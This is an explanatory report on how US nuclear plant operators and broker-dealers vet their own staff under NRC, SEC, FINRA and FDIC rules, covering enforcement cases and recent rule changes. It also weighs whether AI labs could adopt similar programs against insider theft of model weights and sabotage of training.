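# Vetting staff under regulation in nuclear power and finance, and whether the model fits AI labs

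## What regulated private vetting is and how nuclear power and finance came to it

Under regulated private vetting, a government agency requires companies to check the backgrounds of their own staff, and the companies carry out the checks and decide whom to trust. In the United States, this duty applies to banks, broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account), and companies that operate nuclear power plants. "Regulated private vetting" is a descriptive phrase, not a legal term. These programs are all meant to guard against insiders, people who misuse access their organization gave them. Fences and passwords do little against a control-room operator or a settlement clerk, who needs access to do the job.

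AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also have insiders. They cannot ask the government to clear their whole staff, because clearances go to people who need classified information, and most lab employees handle none. The obvious alternative is private vetting, which nuclear power and finance have used for decades.

### Who does what

The nuclear version is more complete than the financial one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires every plant operator to run an access authorization program to decide who may enter or affect the plant without an escort. This permission, called unescorted access, covers the plant's protected area, which lies behind the security barrier, and the vital areas inside it, which hold the equipment that keeps radiation from the public. According to the NRC's public summary, *Access Authorization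 Programs*, the operator must show that each person with this permission is trustworthy and reliable, poses no unreasonable risk to public health or the common defense, and is not a threat to interrupt normal operations or commit radiological sabotage.

The operator of a nuclear plant writes its access authorization program into the plant's security plan, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve. The operator, or a contractor working to the same standard, then checks the applicant's past and arranges a psychological assessment and a drug test. An employee of the operator, the reviewing official, weighs the results and alone decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable enough. Supervisors watch for changes in behavior afterwards, the operator audits its own program, and NRC inspectors check that all of this happens. The NRC does not ordinarily judge individual applicants.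 The industry guidelines attached to its June 1991 regulatory guide, *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants*, leave the final decision to the operator.

The investigation and the decision are private, but some of the records come from the government. According to those guidelines, a 1986 anti-terrorism act requires utilities to run the criminal record check through the FBI.

Finance is arranged the same way, with an extra layer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires firms to fingerprint staff, and a self-regulatory body, run by the industry under SEC oversight, sits between the SEC and the firms. In the 1980s this was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), now FINRA. NASD's *Notice To Members 83-3* (1983) reprinted an SEC release on how far this body could help. It could store a firm's fingerprint cards and pass on what the FBI sent back, but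 the broker-dealer remained responsible for fingerprinting, so it had to receive copies of everything, especially any criminal history.

A security clearance is a government decision, after a government investigation, that a person may see classified information. The NRC grants clearances too. GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined them in *Nuclear Regulation* (1988) and counted about 10,600 in force. The Office of Personnel Management or the FBI investigated, and the NRC decided. Under private vetting, the employer both investigates and decides. The employer also pays for the whole program, whereas the taxpayer usually pays for clearances, with exceptions such as the fee the NRC charged for its own (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Credit Checks*, 1989). When GAO found in 1988 that the computer system behind the clearances held incorrect information, it faulted the NRC. If a plant operator's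 files are wrong, the NRC faults the operator, which cannot cite a government certificate in its defense.

The term "access authorization" has two meanings in these documents. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Personnel Security Program* (1999), a directive on the agency's internal security, it means a security clearance, which is separate from unescorted access to a plant. For plant operators, it means the company's own program.

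### How plant operators came to vet their own staff

The nuclear industry nearly got clearances instead of private vetting. In 1974 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could set standards for screening employees of the companies it licensed, and on March 17, 1977 the agency published a proposal. *The NRC's Proposed Screening Program* (O'Brien 1978), an analysis from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that under the proposal virtually all employees of licensed facilities would have needed a clearance, and most would have needed the equivalent of top secret. The NRC was concerned about insiders conspiring to steal nuclear material or to sabotage a facility and expose the public to radiation. It conceded that clearances would not entirely solve the insider problem, but argued from experience that they substantially reduced the risk.

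One commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected that "no convincing justification has thus far been developed" for thinking a government-run program was necessarily the best approach. The commissioner knew of no systematic analysis of how industry already vetted its employees, and thought that experience might supply the outline of a program for reactors. O'Brien reported that about 100 individuals and organizations commented on the proposal, and about 25 of them suggested a public hearing. Marjorie Nordlinger, a staff lawyer, later took the commissioners through the alternatives at a Commission meeting.

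GAO reported that in December 1988, eleven years after the proposal, the NRC was still considering whether to issue regulations for power plants or only a policy statement. The NRC gave clearances to utility employees only if they needed classified information or special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium). The utilities had meanwhile set up screening programs voluntarily. The skeptical commissioner had in effect prevailed, though more through delay than through any study of which approach worked better. The lack of such a study still weakens any claim that private vetting is as good as a clearance.

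In August 1989 the industry's association, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, put existing practice into written guidelines, drafted by a working group of utility executives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its access rule in 1991 and that year accepted the guidelines as a way of meeting it, with two changes. The utilities had offered a review procedure only to their permanent employees, and the NRC extended it to contractors' staff and temporary workers whose access a plant had denied or revoked. The utilities had also wanted to exempt from fresh screening anyone who had held valid access at any time in the previous year. The NRC limited the exemption to people with at least 180 days of uninterrupted access, since otherwise some workers would have kept their badges with neither a full screening nor a reasonable period under observation. The rule, *Personnel access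 authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, gave operators until April 27, 1992 to put a program in place and certify that they had done so.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) much more directive. It sent operators advisories on access on September 14 and October 6, turned some of their contents into orders in February 2002, and on January 7, 2003 issued security order EA-02-261, which dealt only with access authorization and took effect immediately. The NRC keeps the details of these orders from the public, but it later listed faster, wider and more thorough background investigations among the results (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2009). Industry kept its drafting role, and in April 2004 the NRC endorsed implementation guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

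The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's orders bound the companies that received them, and the agency had always meant to turn the orders into general regulations. It did so in a 2009 rule, which took effect that May and gave existing operators until March 31, 2010 to comply. The rule tightened many of the older requirements and extended vetting to people who could harm a plant by electronic means. It also required operators to share information with one another and periodically recheck people they had already approved.

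That rule is still in force, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to relax it. In June 2026, acting on a presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens, the agency proposed *modernizing security requirements* (2026), which covers guards, drills and drug testing as well as vetting. In the press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, Chairman Ho K. Nieh argued that the existing regulations reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dramatically weaken their protection, and said the clear aim was to save them money. The agency estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate, and nearly all of it would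 go to industry, so the group is right about who gains. Whether security would suffer is harder to judge, but the changes to vetting look like trims to a program that would keep its basic design. Comments closed on July 27, 2026.

### How banks and broker-dealers came to it

Finance started earlier, with a narrower rule. Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act of 1950 bars a person convicted of a crime of dishonesty or breach of trust from working at an insured bank, unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents in writing. The choice of crimes shows that the rule was meant to prevent embezzlement and fraud by bank insiders. The public had a direct stake in preventing these crimes because the FDIC repays depositors when an insured bank fails. The bar depends on the conviction, so the bank has to check for one but does not have to judge the person's character.

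In 1975 Congress added Section 17(f)(2) to the Securities Exchange Act, which requires broker-dealers to fingerprint their partners, directors, officers and employees and send the prints to the federal government for a check against criminal records. Stock was still commonly issued on paper then, and a clerk with access to the certificates could steal many of them. The exemptions that the SEC wrote into the rule in 1982 closely matched that risk. According to the release that NASD reprinted, a class of staff could be exempted if they had no access to securities, money or the original books and records of either. Firms that sold only products without paper certificates, such as mutual fund shares, did not have to fingerprint most of their staff.

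Those firms also needed insurance or a bond to cover customers' losses from fraud or crime by the exempted staff. The SEC thought it fair to make such a firm choose between paying for fingerprinting and paying for insurance, a choice that a regulator can offer only where money can repair the harm.

### Sabotage, theft, and what an AI lab has to lose

Insurance could not replace vetting at a reactor, where the worst outcome is a release of radiation and the person who causes it might have no criminal record and nothing to gain. Nuclear vetting therefore covers the whole person, including psychological state and conduct on the job. The operator's program is tied so closely to the risk of sabotage that in 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting new plants start it later. Today a program must be running before nuclear fuel arrives on site. The agency would move the deadline to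 the first loading of fuel into the reactor, reasoning that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was in transit.

Neither regime was built around espionage by a foreign government. The NRC says its design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, focuses on non-state actors. In finance, the typical culprit is motivated by money.

An AI lab has three things to guard, and only some of them resemble what plants and brokers protect.

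- **Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Taking them is theft, as with share certificates. But an issuer can cancel a stolen certificate and print another. A copied file cannot be called back, and the original stays where it was, so nobody need notice a loss.
- **Algorithmic secrets** are the methods that make training work or make it cheaper. Much of this knowledge sits in people's memories and leaves the building when they change jobs, whether or not they mean any harm.
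- **The integrity of training and safeguards** is what suffers if an employee corrupts the data or code behind a model so that it misbehaves later, or disables the controls that keep it from helping with dangerous requests. This is the lab's version of sabotage, and the nuclear programs are the nearer model for it.

Banks and nuclear plants vet staff for different purposes, and a lab that copied either program whole would also adopt its purpose. A bank looks first for past crimes of dishonesty. A plant operator also looks for impairment, instability and changes in behavior. An engineer who copies model weights for a foreign state, or out of conviction, might have excellent reviews and show none of these signs. These differences in purpose affect whom a lab would need to vet, which records are worth buying, and what supervisors should watch for.

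No US agency licenses AI labs as the NRC licenses reactors, so a lab that set up such a program today would copy only the employer's part of the arrangement, with no regulator to set the standard and inspect the results.

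## Deciding whose access requires vetting

An employer can decide whom to vet by job title, listing the positions covered, or by access, covering anyone who can reach what it wants to protect. A list of titles is easy to maintain because the personnel department can produce it from the payroll. But it misses contractors and staff of sister companies, who are not on that payroll, and employees whose work no longer matches their titles. Vetting by access covers these people if the employer knows who can reach what, but large organizations often do not.

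Nuclear operators decide whom to vet based on access. The rule for broker-dealers starts with a person's position in the firm, then uses access to determine whom the firm may exempt. Several large firms have wrongly left out thousands of people.

### Whoever can enter a plant, or affect it from outside

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule applies to anyone an operator intends to give unescorted access, including contractors' employees. It extends to anyone whose duties allow them to act electronically, on site or remotely, in ways that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A technician who maintains plant systems from another state must therefore be vetted even if they never visit the plant. The rule also covers armed guards, alarm station operators and the leaders of tactical response teams.

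The program also covers the people who run it, since a dishonest reviewing official could let in an accomplice without going near the reactor. Psychologists who assess applicants and staff who manage the databases of personal files must either join the program or pass a very similar evaluation. Outside screeners who only gather records get a lighter check of identity, credit, three years of employment and reputation, plus a criminal record search with a state or local court or agency where the person has lived, which could miss a conviction in another state. The lighter standard has some logic because someone else decides who gets access, but a screener could effectively make that decision by leaving a conviction out of a file.

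Operators may add other people to the program. They must give unescorted access to staff whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified as suitable.

A nuclear plant operator does not have to vet everyone who enters the plant. A person without unescorted access can enter with an authorized escort who stays with them. Vetting is meant to find reasons to distrust a person, whereas an escort limits what the person can do, trusted or not. Escorts suit short visits better than long or technical work, because the escort has to be there the whole time and may not understand what a specialist is doing to the equipment.

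If another plant has denied someone access, or ended it on unfavorable terms, an operator also may not admit that person, even under escort, until they have completed the full initial vetting. The same ban applies to electronic actions, "under supervision or otherwise", so the Commission seems to regard a supervised computer session as the electronic counterpart of an escorted visit.

Passing the vetting does not give staff access to every area. The operator must keep a list of the people authorized to enter each vital area in non-emergency conditions, limited to those with a continuing need to work there. The manager who directs their work must approve the list, and it must be updated and reapproved at least every 31 days. Different people therefore decide whether someone is trustworthy and whether they need access. A mechanic who moves to another job should come off the list within a month,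 despite being as trustworthy as before.

### Everyone at a broker-dealer, less the exempt

Rule 17f-2, the SEC's fingerprinting rule, works in the opposite direction. Its text, in eCFR's *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel*, the online edition of the regulation, starts with every partner, director, officer and employee. The firm may then exempt a person who meets three conditions together:

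- The person does not sell securities.
- The person does not regularly have access to the keeping, handling or processing of securities, money, or the original books and records relating to them.
- The person does not directly supervise anyone who does these things.

A press officer would usually be exempt from vetting, but a settlement clerk would not. The clerk's manager would not be exempt either, because the manager may never touch a customer's money but can tell the clerk what to do with it.

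A firm that claims the exemption must keep a written notice that identifies the exempt positions, describes their duties, and sets out the security measures that keep people without fingerprints on file away from the securities, money and records. This requirement addresses an apparent gap left by the word "regularly", because someone who gets at the records once a year could meet the second condition, and one opportunity is enough for theft. Without this notice, a firm cannot claim the exemption and must by default fingerprint everyone.

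Broker-dealers divide their staff into registered and non-registered people. Registered staff are, broadly, those who sell or trade securities and their managers, and the firm registers each of them with FINRA on Form U4. The firm reports non-registered staff, such as clerks and operations workers, on Form NRF. The non-registered group can be much larger. FINRA's *In the Matter of the Continued Membership of Barclays Capital Inc* (2023) lists about 3,070 registered representatives at the firm and 13,944 non-registered employees in the fingerprinting system, more than four for every representative.

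The difference matters because registration provides an automatic check for missing fingerprints. According to FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Fingerprint Processing*, if a registered person's prints do not arrive within 30 days of the Form U4, FINRA changes the registration to inactive and the person must stop doing business. A clerk has no registration to suspend, so if the firm forgets to fingerprint one, the clerk keeps working and the firm has to notice the omission itself.

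Deciding whom to vet is simpler for banks. The Section 19 bar on people with convictions for dishonesty applies to work at an insured bank in general, so a bank has to check tellers and loan officers alike for such convictions. Many large banks also own broker-dealers, so staff in the same group can fall under two laws with different lists of disqualifying events. FINRA describes the banking list as more limited.

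Investment advisers that are not also broker-dealers fall outside this arrangement. The FINRA guidance refers them to the states, and not every state requires fingerprints. Two people with similar access to clients' affairs can face different checks because their employers are registered differently.

### Thousands of people whom four firms missed

Between 2017 and 2024, FINRA settled with four large broker-dealers over non-registered staff. All four consented to the findings without admitting or denying them. In each case, FINRA's concern was that the firm could not tell whether these staff were subject to statutory disqualification, which bars anyone with a listed conviction or regulatory order from the securities business unless a regulator grants an exception.

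| Firm | Date | Fine | People not properly checked | Disqualified people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Securities | November 21, 2017 | $1.25 million | about 8,600 | 4 |
| Citigroup Global Markets | July 29, 2019 | $1.25 million | about 10,400 | 3 |
| Barclays Capital | August 22, 2024 | $1.25 million | 3,980 | unknown; at least 1,414 had left |
| SG Americas Securities | December 6, 2024 | $950,000 | about 2,000 | none among those checked; 990 had left |

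The two older cases mainly involved screening against the wrong list. FINRA found that J.P. Morgan had failed to fingerprint about 2,000 people on time. The firm had fingerprinted others but checked the results only against the convictions named in banking law and a list of its own, so it did not screen properly for other felonies or for disciplinary action by financial regulators. The failures affected 8,600 people, or 95 percent of its non-registered staff, and lasted from January 2009 to May 2017. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Slams J.P. Morgan Securities Over Background Check Failures* (2017) reported the same period on the day of the fine. One of the four disqualified people had been with the firm for ten years and another for eight.

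Citigroup made much the same mistake from January 2010 to May 2017, screening broker-dealer staff as if they were only bank staff (ThinkAdvisor, *FINRA Fines Citigroup for Inadequate Background Checks*, 2019). FINRA also found that Citigroup had fingerprinted at least 520 people after they started work, and could not establish whether it had fingerprinted at least 520 others on time.

The Barclays case was about people who never entered the vetting process. FINRA (2024) found that the firm had not fingerprinted 2,317 non-registered people abroad and 1,663 in the United States on time. Its written procedures did not require fingerprints from non-registered people abroad, and it had no procedure for determining whether any employee was exempt. According to Global Relay's *FINRA settles with Barclays Capital over fingerprinting, screening issues*, a trade press account, the failure abroad began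 in January 2013, and Barclays has since fingerprinted 1,797 people who still work with it. Barclays had begun to fix the problem before FINRA investigated.

The fingerprinting rule has no general exemption for foreign staff. Under the FINRA guidance, a firm should ask the SEC for relief if local law forbids fingerprinting. Firms must submit fingerprints taken abroad on paper cards, because electronic vendors are not allowed to handle them. Where prints are missing, the loss of security may be small, because an FBI search returns only what the FBI holds, which is probably little for someone who has never lived in the United States.

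The people SG Americas had not fingerprinted worked for affiliates, companies under the same ownership as the broker-dealer. FINRA (2025) reported that the firm had run background checks on them but began taking their fingerprints only after FINRA opened an investigation.

Rule 17f-2 covers "employees", so a firm might reasonably ask why it must fingerprint another company's staff. In *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Fingerprinting Failures*, the lawyer Glen Barrentine thought that regulators probably read the word to include people at affiliates who handle the broker-dealer's securities, money or original records, and he advised firms to fingerprint them. The SG Americas settlement puzzled him more. He wrote in *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures* that FINRA had not described what the affiliates' staff did, which could mean that every non-registered associated person at an affiliate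 needs fingerprinting, whatever their access. That seems to go further than FINRA intended. According to the FINRA summary, the firm must identify the affiliates' staff who are "required to be fingerprinted", which implies that some are not. The firm settled, so the case did not produce a contested ruling on the point.

The known harm from these failures is small. FINRA identified seven disqualified people among the roughly 19,000 whom J.P. Morgan and Citigroup had not properly checked, and did not report that any of the seven had stolen from a customer. SG Americas found nobody disqualified among those it eventually fingerprinted. But Barclays and SG Americas together could not check 2,404 people who had already left, and Barclays could not count the former staff abroad whom it should have fingerprinted. Late vetting misses people who have left, including anyone who stole something and then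 resigned.

The firms seem to have lost track of whom the rule covered, and their regulator took years to catch them. Cost does not look like the main explanation. The fines come to roughly $120 to $475 for each person missed, while the FBI charged $10 to process a set of prints until October 2026. Collection and handling cost extra, but probably not enough to make skipping the prints worth the fine.

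A central database did not make up for the missing fingerprints. In December 2023, FINRA stated that Barclays employed no disqualified people, relying on the Central Registration Depository (CRD), where FINRA keeps firms' registration and fingerprint records. Eight months later, Barclays reached the settlement over 3,980 people it had not fingerprinted on time. FINRA's statement may have been true, but the CRD cannot reveal a criminal record for someone whose fingerprints the firm never sent.

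### Working back from the asset

A better check on the rule's scope is for the employer to list everyone whose badge, key or computer account gives access to the asset, then compare that list with the people it has vetted. Anyone who has access but has not been vetted is a gap, whatever their title, employer or country.

Nuclear operators come close to this for the vital areas, because a manager has to review the list of names every 31 days. They cover electronic access less well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule depends on what a person's "duties and responsibilities" permit, not on what the person's account can do. On a literal reading, an employee who can reach a control system only because somebody configured an account badly may not need vetting, since the employee's duties don't include that access. The operator should remove the permission, but has to find it first. Network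 administrators can create such permissions, and the rule puts them among the staff whom operators recheck more often.

Rule 17f-2 requires part of the same exercise from broker-dealers, whose notice must describe how the firm keeps everyone without fingerprints on file away from the securities, money and records. A firm could meet that duty with a paragraph that nobody tests. If the firm had both lists, comparing its actual accounts with its fingerprint file would have shown in an afternoon that the file left out an office in India or an affiliate. An AI lab could make the same comparison for the accounts that can read its model weights, but not for the methods that its staff remember.

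## Checking identity and history before granting access

A nuclear operator's reviewing official may refuse an applicant as soon as something disqualifying turns up, but may not grant unescorted access until every check is complete. Most of these checks compare the applicant's own account of the past few years with other sources. They are less reliable when those sources aren't independent of the applicant, and several steps fall back on people or documents that the applicant supplies.

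### The applicant's account and proof of identity

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule, the operator may not begin any part of the investigation until the applicant signs a consent form, which also lets the operator share what it learns with other plants. Applicants may review and correct the information, and they may withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal ends the application, but investigators finish any check already under way, and the operator records the withdrawal where other plants can see it. Without that record, an applicant whose former employer was about to mention a theft could withdraw and apply to another plant that knew nothing about the withdrawal.

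The applicant then fills in a personal history questionnaire. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the industry guidance that turns the rule into procedures, requires applicants to disclose their criminal history since age 18. They also answer questions about drugs, alcohol and past denials of access, going back up to five years. The operator must warn them in writing that refusing to answer, giving false information or hiding an earlier denial is enough to lose access. Investigators use the answers to decide where to look and can check them against what they find.

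Next, the operator must verify that the applicant is the person named on the questionnaire. It must confirm that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant and, for a foreign national, that the claimed immigration status is correct. Under the industry guidance, staff also compare the applicant with a valid photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license. The operator then checks that the fingerprint results fit the claimed identity, although prints can expose a false name only if the FBI already has them on file under a different name.

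Immigration status can be hard to confirm, because a Department of Homeland Security database may list someone as ineligible for employment who may still lawfully do business in the United States. In guidance announced in February, the NRC (2026) therefore allowed operators to use other methods, by "evaluating an accumulation of information".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would go further by removing the detailed identity steps from the rule, leaving some in guidance. The agency argues that operators would still report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which runs the terrorist watchlist. That seems a weak substitute, because a watchlist search checks whether a name belongs to a suspect without confirming that it is the applicant's real name.

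### Employers, credit and references

The employment check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. For the most recent year, investigators must contact every employer, however brief the job. For the two years before that, they need to contact only the employer where the applicant claims to have worked longest in each calendar month.

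Suppose that eighteen months ago an applicant worked twenty days for a pipefitting contractor and five days for a warehouse, which fired him for stealing. Investigators call the contractor, but they will hear about the warehouse only if the applicant lists the dismissal, a reference mentions it or the police arrested him.

Investigators ask each employer for the dates of employment, the reason the person left, any disciplinary history and whether the employer would hire the person again. The industry guidance adds nine questions, nearly all about drugs and alcohol. If the person was out of work for a month or more, investigators ask references or relatives what the person was doing. Students must show that they enrolled and received grades. Investigators check veterans' service against their discharge papers and with their last duty station.

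Many employers will not answer such questions. The rule gives them three business days, after which the operator records the failure to respond and turns to another source, such as a former supervisor or co-worker. If it cannot find one, Nuclear Energy Institute guidance allows it to use pay stubs, tax forms or union records from the applicant. These can prove that the applicant held a job, but not how they behaved in it. A screening company may also keep a log of employers that refuse to answer and, for those employers, go straight to the alternative source, provided it confirms each refusal every quarter.

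Another weakness in the guidance is that an employer can satisfy the requirement by replying to all the questions "in accordance with its policy on providing information", even if that policy is to say very little. If an employer replies after the three days, the operator must evaluate the reply, but it need not delay access while it waits. The employment check is therefore fairly reliable for establishing where someone worked, but much less so for establishing why they left.

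The credit check has an advantage here because the applicant does not write the report. The operator must review the full file held by a national credit agency, however far back it goes, and look for signs of Social Security number misuse. Investigators also compare the report with the jobs and addresses on the questionnaire. Under the guidance, poor repayment alone would not typically disqualify anyone, so the report may be more useful for showing where a person has lived than what they owe. The NRC's June proposal would drop repeat credit checks but keep this initial one, which the agency still considers important.

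For applicants who have lived abroad and lack seven years of American credit history, the operator must document its attempts to get credit information from the other country. Those attempts satisfy the rule even if the operator receives no information.

References are meant to supply what records leave out. Investigators must interview at least two people whom the applicant did not list, known in the industry as developed references. They cannot be close relatives, live with the applicant, or have confirmed the applicant's employment. They must have known the applicant for at least six months and been in contact within the last six. Investigators ask them about emotional stability, crime, drugs and alcohol, and "susceptibility to coercion or bribery", which is not among the questions for employers.

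Investigators typically start looking for unlisted references by asking the ones the applicant listed, so a careful applicant can still influence whom they find by listing friends who will name other friends. A past employer or a neighbor would probably be a better starting point, and the guidance permits both.

### The psychological assessment

Nuclear operators must also assess applicants' psychological state, which neither the securities rules nor the banking rules require. The assessment applies to anyone who is seeking access for the first time or whose access lapsed more than a year ago. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist conducts it and must follow their profession's ethical principles.

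The applicant takes a standardized written test that looks for signs of personality disturbance or mental illness. The clinician sets a threshold for each scale before anyone takes the test. If a score falls outside the threshold in a way that may bear on trustworthiness, the applicant must have a clinical interview. Setting the thresholds beforehand stops a plant that is short of welders from deciding afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable.

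Members of the critical group, who fill the most sensitive roles, such as reactor operators and network administrators, are interviewed whatever they score on the written test. Under the industry guidance, a supervisor must watch applicants take the test, and the interview is loosely structured and need not be face to face. If the clinician suspects a medical cause, a physician reviews the case, including whether prescribed drugs could impair the person's judgment. The clinician then makes a recommendation to the reviewing official, who decides.

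The rule requires the written test in every assessment, but the 2014 guidance requires it only for the critical group. Operators "may" use it for other applicants, with an interview for anyone who does not take it. An interview may well probe more deeply than the test, but it depends more on the interviewer, so two plants could reach different views of the same person.

The psychological test is designed to detect disturbance, which someone who steals for a cause or for pay may not have. A clinician might notice evasiveness in an interview, but most applicants outside the critical group are not interviewed if their scores are normal. Of the nuclear industry's vetting steps, this is the one whose benefit is hardest to predict for an AI lab worried about theft of model weights.

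Before an applicant gets a badge, the operator also tests them for drugs and alcohol, and they must train in behavioral observation and pass an examination on it. The investigators' information is valid for only 30 days, so the reviewing official must decide before it expires.

### Brokers can start before the checks finish

Broker-dealers investigate less and allow people to start sooner. FINRA's Rule 3110(e) requires a firm to look into an applicant's character, business reputation, qualifications and experience before applying to register them, but leaves most of the method to the firm. On Form U4, the applicant lists ten years of employment and five years of addresses, and answers questions about convictions, regulatory actions, customer complaints and bankruptcies. The firm has 30 days after filing the form to verify it, and must at least search public records. If the person was registered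 before, the firm must also review the most recent Form U5, on which the last employer reported the departure.

The fingerprints can follow within the same 30 days. According to FINRA's *Submit Fingerprints*, once the fingerprints arrive, the person's status becomes "Approved Pending Results", and they may do business while the FBI searches. A broker could therefore deal with customers for several weeks before the firm learned of a conviction the broker had hidden.

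Regulators can probably accept brokers starting work before their checks are finished, because the firm can repay whatever a dishonest broker costs customers in the first month. Repayment would not undo the theft of an AI lab's model weights, which an engineer could copy in an afternoon.

Non-registered staff file no Form U4, so the fingerprint check is the main regulatory safeguard for them.

The rules for banks specify less about how to check an applicant but are stricter about when to do it. To enforce the Section 19 bar, the FDIC expects a bank to make a reasonable inquiry into an applicant's history, which can begin with a written application listing the applicant's convictions. The FDIC does not prescribe a number of years to review, a set of references or a psychological test, and it does not require every bank to take fingerprints. A bank may make a conditional offer, but the applicant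 may not start work until the bank has determined that Section 19 does not bar them. Many banks check more than the FDIC requires, particularly for staff who handle large sums.

### Where a fingerprint goes

A broker-dealer can have a person's fingerprints taken with a scanner or on an inked card. It may use its own scanner or send the person to a vendor that FINRA has certified. According to FINRA's fingerprint guidance, before the appointment the person must receive notice of how the FBI will use the prints and instructions for correcting a criminal record, and must consent in writing.

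The prints then go to a channeler, an FBI-approved contractor that submits fingerprints and returns the results. FINRA uses one channeler, First Advantage Biometrics, formerly Sterling. First Advantage's staff check the quality of the images and whether the personal details match the CRD, FINRA's registration database. Good prints go to the FBI, which usually answers within 48 hours, and the result appears in the CRD. Since October 1, 2026, the FBI has charged $13 a set.

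A firm may not notice that a fingerprint submission has failed. If the channeler rejects a smudged set, nothing reaches the FBI or appears in the CRD. The channeler emails the firm or its vendor, and FINRA suggests that firms make sure their mail filters don't block the message. If the FBI finds the prints illegible, the CRD shows that result and the firm must send new sets one at a time, up to three in total. After a third failure, FINRA can ask the FBI to search by name, but only if the FBI had found possible matches for at least one of the sets. Some people with worn fingertips may therefore never get a conclusive search.

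Nuclear operators send fingerprints to the NRC rather than through a channeler. Under the fingerprint rule published by FindLaw, the NRC checks the form for errors, passes the prints to the FBI and sends the operator everything the FBI returns. Staff who already hold an active security clearance need not give prints. The industry guidance requires the operator to confirm the clearance with the sponsoring agency rather than accept a letter the applicant brings. The same guidance lets applicants bring their own copies of transcripts and military discharge papers, unless the copies look altered.

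### What the FBI cannot report

An FBI search compares a person's fingerprints with those on file. Much of the file comes from other police forces and courts, and the search will not show an arrest that they never sent. When a person disputes an entry, the FBI generally asks the agency that supplied it to correct or confirm it.

Agencies may also report an arrest without reporting how the case ended. The reviewing official then sees an assault charge, for example, and cannot tell whether a jury convicted the person or the prosecutor dropped the case. The nuclear fingerprint rule bars operators from denying access solely because of an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome. An operator must also show the applicant the FBI record before a final denial and allow at least ten days to start a challenge. These protections are fair to the applicant, but the operator still has to find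 out what happened, usually from the court that heard the case.

The result also goes out of date almost immediately. The California Department of Justice (2025) noted in a bulletin to employers and licensing bodies that these organizations had historically received a single federal response, based on the person's record when their fingerprints were submitted. An arrest the following week would not appear unless the employer subscribed to a service such as the FBI's Rap Back.

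Foreign convictions are the largest gap, because most foreign police forces do not send their records to the FBI. The other checks are also weaker for recent arrivals. Someone who arrived last year has little American credit history, and their former employers may be hard to reach within three business days. An operator can complete every required step and still know little about the applicant's life before they came to the United States. AI labs recruit researchers worldwide, so they would face this problem with a larger share of their staff than most power plants do.

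### Reusing prints

People who move between regulated jobs often have to give fingerprints again, even when an earlier employer sent a usable set. A policy that the FBI (2026) circulated in January could change that. The National Crime Prevention and Privacy Compact Council, which sets rules for using criminal records outside law enforcement, approved it in May 2024. The new policy replaces a 2010 policy that let organizations reuse prints only for their original purpose.

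An organization may now reuse prints for a new purpose if it meets four conditions:

- The law authorizes it to run the national check and to keep the prints.
- The applicant starts the request.
- Someone verifies the applicant's identity biometrically before the reuse.
- The FBI has not previously rejected the prints for poor quality.

The organization also needs a government official's approval, which it must arrange with the FBI's Compact Officer if it submits through a channeler. The FBI encourages organizations to set a limit, such as three or five years, after which they take new prints. Fingers can scar over time, and having more sets from the same person helps investigators because a partial print from a crime scene may match one set and not another.

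FINRA has told firms to do nothing yet. It sent the FBI questions about the policy earlier in 2026 and, as of August 7, was still waiting for guidance, including on how firms would get approval. Until the guidance arrives, FINRA accepts only fingerprints taken for the securities fingerprinting law, so a bank cannot pass a teller's prints to its own broker-dealer.

One obstacle is that the policy is for organizations that may keep prints, whereas FINRA's vendors must delete them when the FBI result arrives or within 30 days, whichever is sooner. Somebody would have to hold the prints securely for years. Since applicants must still prove their identity biometrically, reusing prints might only shorten the appointment, without making the search cheaper.

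### The lighter program for some new reactors

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that includes a shorter vetting program for some of them. Roughly, a plant qualifies if the company running it can show that sabotage would not release radiation above set limits, even if guards and operators did nothing to stop it.

*Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, the eCFR text of section 73.120, still requires these operators to obtain signed consent and carry out a background investigation, a credit check and an FBI fingerprint search. It does not require a psychological assessment. Staff must still watch one another for worrying behavior, in person or by video, but without the full course of training and examinations that existing plants run. The operator repeats the FBI check within ten years, while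 existing plants repeat it within five years for most staff.

The program is stricter on employment history. It borrows most of its background investigation from Part 37, the rules for guarding dangerous radioactive materials, which have required operators to verify seven years of employment rather than three. That requirement may change, since NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed revisions to Part 37 in April. A schedule published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, listed the final rule for November 23, 2026.

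The June proposal would let reactors licensed under the older rules use section 73.120 if they pass a similar test. The agency justifies the relief on the grounds that human actions pose a lower security risk at such plants. Comments were due by July 27, but NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) extended the deadline.

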